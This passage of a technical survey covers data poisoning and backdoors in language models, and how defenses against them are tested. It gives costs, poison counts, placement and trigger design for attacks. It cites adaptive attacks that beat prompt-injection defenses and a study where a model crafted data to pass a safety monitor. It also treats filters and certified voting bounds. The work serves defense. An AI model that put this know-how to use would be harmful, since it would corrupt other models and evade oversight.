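Each run in *PoisonForge* made six passes over about 1,000 examples (171,000 tokens). For a model with 8 billion parameters, that takes about $5 \times 10^{16}$ operations, roughly 1/400,000 of the number in the 13-billion-parameter pretraining run from the earlier cost estimate. A run took about 30 minutes on one GPU, which costs a dollar at $2 an hour. Since 100 updates with exact metagradients take as much compute as 530 to 600 training runs, the whole optimization would cost around $550. The actual cost would be higher because the exact method runs more slowly than ordinary training, but a single researcher could afford even ten times as much.

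| | Pretraining, 13 billion parameters | Fine-tuning, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 260 billion | About 1 million |
| Operations for one run | $2 \times 10^{22}$ | $5 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Size of one optimizer state | 156 gigabytes | 2 gigabytes with an adapter |
| Approximate price of 100 exact updates | 30 million dollars | 550 dollars |
| Starting parameters | Random and unknown to the attacker | Public, if the victim starts from an open model |

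The optimizer state is small because low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) trains only small added matrices, called an adapter. One adapter setting in *PoisonForge* would add about 170 million trainable parameters to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Gradients must still pass through the original weights, so adapters save much more memory than computation. With 2-gigabyte states, an attacker could store every step of a 300-step run in about 600 gigabytes and wouldn't need REPLAY.

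Fine-tuning an open model also makes the attack easier, because the attacker can download the same starting weights as the victim. The image attackers needed several surrogates partly because each victim began from a different random network. With an open model, the only random differences are the adapter's initialization and the order of the data. The attacker loses this advantage when a developer fine-tunes its own unreleased model. In either case, the attacker still has to guess the clean data and the learning rate, and turn gradients into real tokens.

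Engstrom and colleagues have computed exact metagradients through a fine-tuning run to choose training data. No published attack appears to have used metagradients to write poisons for a model with billions of parameters, even though the compute required is no longer an obstacle.

### Counting poisons in fine-tuning data

Souly and colleagues repeated their poison-count test for fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary instructions mixed with harmful questions. Half of the harmful questions contained a trigger and were followed by an answer that complied, while the rest had no trigger and were followed by a refusal.

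Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisons the attack needed. The team used an automated search to find a formula for the success rate, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the poison count:

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.86 \, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

To keep the success rate constant as the dataset grows from $n_1$ to $n_2$, the attacker has to keep $0.86^{\beta} \ln n$ constant. The poison count must therefore rise by

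$$\frac{\ln(\ln n_2 / \ln n_1)}{\ln(1/0.86)}$$

When a dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, this means between three and four extra poisons. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula, so the slow growth is more reliable than the exact numbers.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface. Teaching it to switch to German after a trigger, with a success rate above 80%, took between 50 and 90 poisons whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered more than the size of the dataset. With 1,000 examples, cutting the learning-rate setting to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number of poisons needed from 20 to 90. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's learning rate could therefore misjudge the number needed by a factor of four or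 more.

The position of the poisons in training also mattered. For the Llama model, the attack worked best when they were spread evenly throughout. When they came at the beginning, further clean training mostly erased the backdoor. Poisons at the end worked if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate had not yet fallen close to zero. An outsider can't choose the position, but training data is usually shuffled at random, which spreads the poisons roughly evenly.

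In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) also report that a small, constant number of poisoned examples was enough regardless of the size of the training set. The models they poisoned were classifiers that serve as safeguards.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an exception, in which success seemed to depend on the percentage of poison rather than the count. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on twice as many of each. That comparison alone doesn't settle the question, because 2,000 poisons may already have been more than enough. But this attack used thousands of examples to shift a model's attitude towards a subject, which differs from linking a rare trigger to one obvious behaviour. As in pretraining, a constant number of poisons may be enough for some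 goals and not others.

### Ten examples, written in different ways

Souly and colleagues varied the number of poisons, whereas *PoisonForge* mostly keeps it at ten, alongside 1,000 clean examples, and varies their content. In this benchmark, the attacker wants the model to mention a year, an animal, a place or a person's name whenever it performs one task, such as writing a poem from a title. The target is either one fixed item, such as "Guatemala", or any member of a category, such as any country in Central America. The poisoned answers mention the item once or five times and are about 100, 500 or 1,000 words long.

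GPT-4o wrote the poisoned answers, a second model rated how naturally they included the item, and the best of up to three attempts went into the training set. This process made the answers look more natural but didn't estimate their effect on the victim model, so the poisons are heuristic.

For poems with medium-length training answers, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Success varied widely between designs, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% with their most effective design. The highest rate was 91.5%. Mentioning the item five times instead of once roughly doubled the success rate. With five mentions, asking for any year in a chosen range worked 77.9% of the time, while asking for any name from a list worked only 12.7%. The models had learned a rule for choosing years, since 82% of the years they wrote never appeared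 in the poison. For names, they mostly repeated two or three names from the examples.

Longer answers were harder to poison, but mentioning the item early could make up for much of the difference. When poisoned answers of 1,000 words mentioned a location in the first fifth of the text, the success rate rose from 15.4% to 55.6%. A handwritten poison can therefore be made several times more effective without computing gradients.

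Training settings had effects just as large. The average success rate was 43.1% for LoRA runs and 4.7% for full fine-tuning. *PoisonForge* attributes the gap to dilution, arguing that the poison has more relative influence when only a few directions can change. However, the LoRA runs also used a learning rate ten times higher. The two methods normally need different learning rates, so the comparison may still be fair, but it doesn't isolate the adapter's effect. Training on the prompts as well as the answers cut average success from 38.6% to 17.7%.

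Model size had no significant effect once the other factors were taken into account. However, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models were significantly more susceptible. The models in the two studies were taught different behaviours, and the second study covered a wider range of sizes, so size may matter for learning harmful behaviour but not much for learning to insert a word into a poem.

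### Poison in more than one stage

Most fine-tuning experiments stop before preference training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* tests whether poison from one training stage survives the next, using Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The trigger is an ordinary sentence, deliberately left unoptimized, that is meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.

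The supervised data contained 4,500 examples of refusals. Poisoning 2% of them (90 examples) gave the attack a success rate above 90% immediately after supervised training. Clean preference training then reduced that rate to nearly zero, which would normally look like a successful defense.

The backdoor was easier to bring back than to create from nothing. One form of preference training, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the model to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. An attacker can poison it by swapping the two answers in some of the pairs. For the smallest Qwen model, the success rates after DPO were:

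| Refusal examples poisoned | Preference pairs poisoned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The study presents the second and third rows as two ways to distribute the same total amount of poison, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so equal totals don't mean equal numbers of examples. Among the rows with poisoned preferences, the fourth has the largest total and the weakest result. The stage at which the attacker adds the poison clearly matters, and in this test the later stage mattered more.

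The interaction was stronger with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that trains the model to earn high scores from a reward model. Poisoning only the supervised data or only 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect. Poisoning both produced a working backdoor in the larger models, but not in the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Adding a clean DPO stage between the two poisoned stages largely suppressed the backdoor again.

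An attacker who optimizes only for success after supervised fine-tuning may therefore choose the wrong poison. Later training can strengthen or remove whatever remains of the behaviour, so the amount that remains matters, and a success rate of zero doesn't measure it.

### Attacks that optimize one part of the poison

In some attacks, an algorithm chooses the trigger, the examples or the wording, and a template supplies the rest. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) optimized the choice of examples. They ranked candidates by a simple model score that roughly estimated how much each would teach the model, then used the highest-ranked ones. This ranking needed no trial fine-tuning runs. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a T5 model treat chosen words and phrases as negative.

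*Learning to Poison Large Language Models for Downstream Manipulation* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to choose the trigger's tokens. The method avoids the bilevel problem by differentiating through a fixed model rather than through the training that follows. A trigger that already pushes the starting model towards the attacker's answer should be easier to reinforce, but the gradient doesn't measure how much the model will learn from the poisoned examples. *PoisonForge* notes that this work concentrates on classification-style tasks, where success means changing a short answer.

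Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, optimize triggers to create a backdoor in preference training that would respond to any angry message accompanying a violent request, including messages that never appeared in the poison. A language model first writes 4,700 angry messages. A frozen model converts each one into a list of numbers, and principal component analysis keeps only the ten directions in which these lists vary most. An algorithm groups similar messages and picks the one nearest the centre of each group as a trigger.

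With 1% of the data poisoned and 100 triggers, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 71.7% of unseen angry messages. Choosing the same number of messages at random gave 62.4%, and using a single rare word gave 47.8%. When the attacker used many triggers, the advantage over random choice ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across the three models in the main comparison and two poison rates. These figures include some harm unrelated to anger, because the poisoned Llama model also gave harmful answers to 23.7% of normal inputs.

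Dutta and colleagues use influence functions to argue that central messages should spread the poison's effect to similar ones, but their algorithm never calculates that influence, and they don't claim that its choices are optimal. The poison is therefore heuristic under the definition used for BetaPoisoning, even though an algorithm selected part of it. The gains show what good coverage of the target inputs can achieve, but not how much a direct estimate of the poison's effect would add.

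The table compares these attacks with SAILS, which Muhamed and colleagues used to choose sets of poisons by fine-tuning the victim model hundreds of times.

| Work | What the algorithm chose | What guided the choice | Training inside the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Examples | A simple model score | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Trigger tokens | Gradients through a fixed model | No |
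| Dutta and colleagues | Trigger messages | Similarity according to a frozen model | No |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Sets of examples | Success measured after fine-tuning | Yes |

### Searching by trial

An attacker who runs training inside the optimization loop, as in SAILS, doesn't need gradients to choose the poison. The success rate after each trial run already reflects the effects of discrete tokens and of interactions between examples, which both cause trouble for gradient methods. It can also reflect the effect of a filter or a second stage of training, as long as the attacker can run a copy of it. At a dollar per run, 1,500 trials on the scale of *PoisonForge* would cost about $1,500.

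Language models can now propose candidate poisons. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model searched for training data that would make a small research model misaligned while passing a safety monitor. Given enough attempts, it succeeded.

Developers can use the same kind of search to make models safer. Anthropic describes AI agents that search for better ways to train out problems such as deception. The agents' best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. An attacker would also need results from a smaller model to carry over to a larger one, although a general training method may transfer more easily than a particular set of poisoned examples.

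Trial and error is also limited because each trial tests a poison in only one setting. A poison that fails among one set of clean examples may work among others.

### When clean data strengthens a poison

*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that mixing clean data into a poisoned dataset can make the poison more effective. The obvious test of a poison, training on it without any clean data, can therefore miss one that works when diluted.

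In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting examples contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists for other users, generated without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the control prompts.

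Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. When the team fixed the dataset at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and was zero when the data were all clean or all poisoned. A Gemma model behaved similarly, but in one run with 100,000 poisoned examples it learned the behaviour without any clean data.

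This experiment depended on hidden similarities between two copies of one model, but the effect also appeared without them. After training on 600 examples that gave archaic bird names to a user called Michael, models showed a 19th-century persona in at most 10% of their answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples that gave current bird names to other users raised the rate to 71.9% for Qwen and 77.3% for Gemma. In a small image classifier, clean examples raised the success rate of a patch trigger from 9.8% to 60.5%.

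Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on regularized regression, and the fitted line with a trigger can illustrate it:

$$y = \theta x + \gamma t$$

Suppose the only training point is the poison, at $x = 3$ with the trigger present ($t = 1$) and the label 6. Any pair of parameters with $3\theta + \gamma = 6$ fits it perfectly. A slight penalty on large parameters selects the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is $\theta = 1.8$ and $\gamma = 0.6$. The ordinary input then contributes 5.4 of the predicted 6.

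Adding the three clean points, which have no trigger, restores the earlier fit, as the slope falls to 1 and $\gamma$ rises to 3 to fit the rest of the poison's label. The trigger now has five times as much effect on a new input with $x = 0$, although the poison hasn't changed. Similarly, the language model learns from the clean lists not to use German for number lists alone, which leaves the name Michael as the distinguishing feature.

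This explanation also suggests that some clean data in other experiments may have helped the attack. Souly and colleagues matched their triggered harmful questions with an equal number of untriggered ones, which were answered with refusals. They included the refusals to keep the model safe without the trigger, but the contrast may also have helped the model learn the trigger.

The clean examples have to resemble the poison for this to work. Unrelated instruction data didn't produce the effect by itself, and weakened it when added to a mixture that did. The effect also required a minimum number of poisons, no matter how much clean data there was. Clarke and colleagues used small models and datasets they had built for the experiments, so it isn't clear how often the effect would occur in a developer's own mixture.

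An attacker who optimizes a poison against a surrogate model also has to choose the surrogate's clean training data. Without contrasting examples in that data, a poison that would work well on the victim could score poorly on the surrogate, and the search would discard it. A developer can make the same mistake by training a test model on a suspicious dataset alone, finding nothing wrong, and then mixing that dataset with the clean examples that activate the poison.

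## What tests with unoptimized poisons show about a defense

Most published tests of defenses use heuristic poisons, often from attacks older than the defense. How much this weakens a test depends on what the defense is meant to do, because a poison that is easy to find in the data may still be very effective if the model trains on it.

### Which poisons the tests use

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 works, 35 of which deal with how attacks hold up against defenses. The defense tested most often was ONION, which deletes words from a prompt if the text reads more fluently without them. This works against a trigger that is a single odd word, but nearly all the attacks in the review remained effective. Some used several trigger words, so deleting one made little difference. Others used a grammatical sentence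 or a style of writing as the trigger. An attacker can make any of these changes without an optimizer.

Another defense, CUBE, looks for unusual clusters in a model's internal representations. It worked well against triggers based on writing style but had almost no effect on an attack that added several triggers one after another and little effect on a clean-label attack. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, criticizes the field for relying on outdated attacks, easy datasets and weak assumptions about the attacker.

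Three recent defenses rely on influence functions, which attackers can also use to craft poisons. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) tested one of them against an attack published in 2023, with a fixed trigger phrase. The main experiment poisoned 1,000 of 50,000 fine-tuning examples. The detector estimates each example's influence on a set of test inputs, reverses the sentiment of the text, and estimates the influence again. It flags examples whose influence is strong and keeps the same sign after the reversal.

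The defense flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisons. A random selection of the same size would have contained about 13. Removing the flagged examples brought the model's answers close to those of a clean model, but the attack had been weak, raising the share of positive answers across 32 tasks from 62.1% to 64.4%. Li also chose test inputs that contained many trigger words, which a developer could do only after noticing the attack.

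*Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes an optimized attack in its tests, but only on image classifiers. The method starts from one misclassified test image. It estimates how much each training image influenced the error, then repeats the estimate after giving the test image a random label and blurring, rotating or recolouring it. These changes should consistently reduce the influence of poisoned images but not of clean ones.

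On CIFAR-10, the method found 99.1% of the poisons that used a simple patch trigger, but only 19.4% of the poisons from *Witches' Brew*. It flagged about 2,900 images to find those 97 poisons. Even so, retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack's success rate to zero. Removing the other 403 poisons left the success rate at 100%, so the attack depended on the small share of poisons that the method had found. An attacker who knew about the defense could try to spread the effect more evenly across the poisons, but Li and colleagues did not test any attack adapted to their method.

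Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) tested adaptive attacks in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*. They fine-tuned nine summarization models on data in which a rule or a language model had altered some of the summaries, for example by reversing their sentiment or changing a fact. Their detector selects the 20% most influential examples and checks them for four kinds of manipulation. One adaptive attack spread the poisons evenly across high, medium and low levels of influence, which reduced the reported recall (the share of poisons found) from 90.4% to 73.8%.

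The true share of poisons that the defense catches may be lower than the reported recall. In the main results, recall is always higher than the share of poisons that reached the second check, which is possible only if recall leaves out the poisons that the first step missed. The adaptive attacks poisoned 10% of the data, far more than most outsiders could, and none of them optimized the poisons' content.

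| Defense tested by | Poisons | Adaptive attack | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | One fixed trigger phrase | No | 1.3 billion parameters |
| Li and colleagues | Patch trigger, trained pattern, *Witches' Brew* | No | ResNet-18 image classifier |
| Thota and Nilizadeh | Summaries altered by rules or a language model | Yes, but not optimized | 13 billion parameters |

The way researchers report results can also make a defense look better than it is. *PoisonForge* warns that testing a single poison design can underestimate a model's vulnerability. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that most evaluations average over randomly chosen targets, although some targets are much easier to attack than others. If a defense reduces the average success rate to 5%, every target might have a 5% chance of being hit, or one target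 in twenty might be hit every time. In the second case, an attacker who can choose that target would always succeed.

### Adaptive attacks on prompt defenses

The best evidence that fixed tests mislead comes from attacks on finished models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it should refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, so that it follows the attacker instead of the user. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against both. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

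In the automated attacks, an algorithm repeatedly generates candidate prompts, runs them against the defended model, scores the results, and uses the best prompts to produce the next candidates. Two defenses that emphasize the user's real instructions had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of injections, but a search adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to ignore injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four separate detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%.

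Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defense worked. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions. An automated search for attack prompts beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about it. When given a description of the method, the search found prompts that made the model act differently in the second run, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

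People were the most reliable attackers. More than 500 entered a competition, and as a group they succeeded on every task in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient-based attacks on prompts unreliable. Their results are therefore mainly a warning about attacks that ignore the defense. A handwritten attack designed with the defense in mind can be a much harder test than an optimized attack that ignores it.

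### How well the comparison fits poisoning

Someone attacking a finished model finds out within seconds whether a prompt worked. One well-known gradient method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to find a 20-token suffix. That search would cost $256,000 if each query were a $1 fine-tuning run, and more than $14 billion if each were a pretraining run for a 13-billion-parameter model, at about $56,000 per run.

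Poisoners can succeed with far fewer trials. Muhamed and colleagues needed 200 to 1,500 fine-tuning runs to find strong sets of poisons. An attacker can also avoid most of the trials by using gradients from a surrogate model, but the poison may not transfer. The difficulty of getting feedback therefore protects pretraining much better than fine-tuning.

The compute needed to train a model does little to protect a filter, because an attacker can run the filter on thousands of candidate documents without training anything. Attacking a filter is therefore similar to attacking a model with prompts, provided the attacker has a copy of the filter or a good imitation of it. The attacks on detectors had access to each detector's confidence score during the search, but someone who posts text on the web may never learn whether a developer kept it.

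The timing also differs, because a prompt attacker can study a defense already in place, while a poisoner often has to publish documents before the developer has decided how to filter them. The developer can also rescan old data with a new filter before each training run. Developers lose this advantage if they keep using a filter that attackers have had time to study.

Nasr and colleagues argue that evaluations should assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and that a defense isn't secure if they can beat it in a day with a cluster of chips. By that standard, the computation needed for exact metagradients is a barrier at frontier scale but not in fine-tuning, and the computation needed for gradient matching is not a barrier in either case.

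### Strength and concealment

Some defenses try to limit what a model learns from poisons already in its training data, for example by adding noise to the gradients, continuing training on clean data, or training against the unwanted behaviour. Direct injection is a fair stress test for these defenses when the attacker wants a backdoor. In the experiments that compared the two, showing the behaviour openly worked better than concealing it with an optimizer. A defense that keeps a model from learning the behaviour from open examples will therefore probably also work against disguised ones, which are less effective.

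One exception is a defense that limits unusually large gradients, which could suppress a few blatant poisons but let through many mild ones whose effects add up. Direct injections also vary widely in strength, as the fine-tuning attack on Kimi-K2.5 showed, so a developer should test many sets of them and report the result for the most damaging one. The developer also needs to show that the attack works with the defense switched off, since stopping an attack that would have failed anyway is not evidence that the defense works.

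Direct injection may be the easiest case for a defense that detects poisons, because the text openly contains the behaviour that an optimizer would hide. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that an easy test can mislead. They found that existing attacks failed against filters that remove unusual training points, then designed new attacks with those filters in mind. With 3% of the data poisoned, the new attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%.

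*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) attributes this weakness to the filters' assumption that poisons lie far from the clean data. An attacker can break that assumption by placing poisons close together, so that they no longer look isolated, or by including the filter in the optimization.

Concealment usually makes a poison less efficient, so a detector has some value even when attackers can evade it. Fendley and colleagues describe an attack that reached 90% success by poisoning 0.145% of the data with wrong labels. With correct labels, it needed 1.5%, about ten times as much. A filter that forces attackers to conceal their poisons could therefore make them place many more. But a test that uses only unconcealed poisons doesn't measure this benefit, because it doesn't show how many concealed ones would get through.

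An attacker can sometimes conceal a poison without using an optimizer. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a poison made without gradients survived 11 defenses that inspect or rewrite training data, including some that stopped standard attacks. When testing a detector, whether the poisons were concealed therefore matters more than whether an algorithm optimized them.

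The argument for direct injection is also weaker when the attacker wants to lower a model's overall accuracy. The poisoned examples then have no single behaviour to demonstrate, so testers often use random errors instead. Random errors were a weak baseline in the early image experiments, and a defense that withstands them may have been tested against an attack much weaker than the best available.

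A developer could reasonably worry about backdoors first, because no optimized attack has been shown to lower a large language model's accuracy and ordinary tests would reveal a big drop. But the lack of a successful attack is weak evidence that the defense would hold, since so few people have tried one at that scale.

### What a perfect filter score proves

Suppose a developer writes 250 poisoned documents of one kind and runs them through a filter, which removes them all. The filter may still miss a few documents of this kind. If its true miss rate is $p$ and each document is an independent trial, the chance of removing all 250 is $(1-p)^{250}$. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

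$$(1-p)^{250} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/250} \approx 0.012$$

So the developer can be 95% confident that the filter misses less than about 1.2% of such documents. An attacker who needs 250 of them in the training data, the number that was enough for the gibberish backdoor, would have to submit at least $250/0.0119$, or about 21,000 documents.

This doesn't show how well the filter catches other kinds of poison. If half the documents of another kind pass, the attacker needs to submit only 500 to get 250 through.

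| Test result | Upper bound on the miss rate | Documents needed for 250 to pass, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 250 of one kind, all removed | 1.2% | At least 21,000 |
| 2,500 of the same kind, all removed | 0.12% | At least 209,000 |
| 25 of each of ten kinds, all removed | 11.3% for each kind | At least 2,200 of any one kind |
| An untested kind that passes half the time | None from the test | 500 |

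Testing ten times as many documents of the same kind makes the bound ten times tighter, but an attacker who switches to the untested kind still needs only 500 documents. Splitting the original 250 documents among ten kinds gives a looser bound for each kind but covers more of the attacker's options. If the kind that needs only 500 documents is among the ten, the test is very likely to expose it, because the chance that the defense would remove all 25 documents of that kind is about one in 34 million.

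A real filter can catch most of one kind of harmful data and almost none of another. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested two automated screens that check fine-tuning data without running the model. They flagged between 76% and 99% of the examples in datasets of bad medical advice and risky financial advice, but at most 2.25% of the examples in any dataset of false facts. One of the false-fact datasets made the model misaligned, and the screens could not distinguish it from a similar one that did not.

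The calculation also assumes that the test documents are a random sample of what the attacker would write. An adaptive attacker would study the documents that passed and write more like them, which would raise the pass rate even for a kind of document the developer had tested.

### Which evidence supports which claim

A developer can offer five types of evidence for a defense. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

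| Evidence | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed poisons | The defense stops these poisons and people who copy them | Any attacker who changes the poison |
| Adaptive heuristic poisons | The defense holds up against people who know how it works and write poisons to evade it | Poisons that people would not think of |
| Optimized attacks on a scaled-down pipeline | The defense withstands this optimizer at this size | Whether the result holds for a larger model |
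| Poisons crafted on a surrogate and tested at full scale | The real model resists poisons that this attacker could transfer to it | Better surrogates and better optimizers |
| Certified bounds | No attack that changes up to a stated number of examples can alter a given output | Larger attacks, and outputs without a certificate |

In every row except the last, the evidence is only as strong as the attack. Nasr and colleagues point out that an experiment cannot prove a defense robust. Researchers can only try hard to break it and fail. But one successful attack, even a simple one, shows that the defense can be beaten.

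Adaptive heuristic tests are the improvement on current practice that takes the least effort. A defense's designers often know its weak points best, so they can spend some time trying to break it, then give others a full description and invite them to try.

To test a defense against optimized poisons, a developer could build a small copy of the whole pipeline, with the same filters, data mixture and later stages of training. On the earlier estimates, 100 exact updates through a 1-billion-parameter pretraining run would cost about $200,000, and approximate methods would cost much less. The developer has an advantage over a real attacker because they know their own data and settings, which an outsider would have to guess. If even this attack fails, an outsider working at the same scale would probably fail too.

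A full-scale test costs at least one training run, and if the attack succeeds, the developer can't release the resulting model. A run costs about $56,000 for the 13-billion-parameter example but more than $250 million at Kaplan's bound for the largest Claude models. Fine-tuning is cheap enough to test on the real model. For pretraining, a developer could test several smaller models and look for a trend across sizes.

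The tests in the third and fourth rows of the table can't be strictly ranked, because they test different things. A scaled-down test can use the strongest optimizer but can't rule out that behaviour changes at larger sizes. A full-scale test avoids that problem, but a negative result might only mean that the surrogate was a poor match for the target model.

### Guarantees from partitioning and voting

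A certified bound is a mathematical guarantee, so it doesn't depend on anyone finding the best attack. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the standard method. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every prediction. Each example's content alone determines which part it goes in, so adding or removing one example affects only one model.

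The proof assumes the worst, which is that a single poison gives the attacker full control of the model trained on it. An attacker who changes $k$ examples then controls at most $k$ votes. Each of those votes can move from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up has $V_2$, the prediction cannot change as long as

$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1$$

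With 500 models and a unanimous vote, the guarantee holds for up to 249 changed examples, whether someone wrote them by hand or optimized them with unlimited computing power.

The size of the guarantee varies with the task. Levine and Feizi certified predictions for at least half the test images against more than 500 added images on a dataset of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the bounds by using each example to train several models, chosen by a fixed plan.

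*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to language models. Text is harder to certify than a label because many answers can be acceptable and each token affects the ones that follow. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also ask how many examples an attacker would have to change to make the model produce one particular harmful output.

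This second guarantee can be useful even when the first offers no protection. Suppose 200 models vote for one token, 200 for another and 100 for a third. The leaders are tied, so a single poison could change the result. But an attacker who wants a fourth token, which has no votes, has to take votes from both leaders until the new token overtakes them. After 133 votes have moved, one leader still has at least 134, so the attacker needs to move 134.

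In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of tool use among 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change about 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the ensemble call a wrong tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another on a single chip took 150 seconds per answer, versus 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require hundreds of times as much hardware.

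The same technique helped against a real attack that was too large for the certificate to cover. The attacker poisoned 10% of a preference dataset, and the developer trained 20 models. Even a unanimous vote among 20 models certifies the result against only nine changes to the dataset. The attack's highest success rate still fell from 48.9% with a single model to 5.7% with the ensemble. This improvement was measured against a fixed attack and isn't guaranteed, so an attacker who knew about the voting might do better.

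These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All the copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could control every vote. To cover pretraining, the developer would have to pretrain each model separately. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents requires a margin of 501 votes, so at least 501 models. If they split the 260 billion tokens of the earlier example, each would get about 519 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with only 26 million parameters.

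A cleverer method might not improve much on partitioning. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to get an answer right, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate at most a number of poisons roughly proportional to $N/n$. Partitioning already comes within a constant factor of this limit. A model may need few examples to learn a simple tool choice, so a useful guarantee could be possible there. For abilities that a model acquires only from most of its pretraining data, $N/n$ is close to 1, and a useful guarantee is almost impossible if the conjecture holds.
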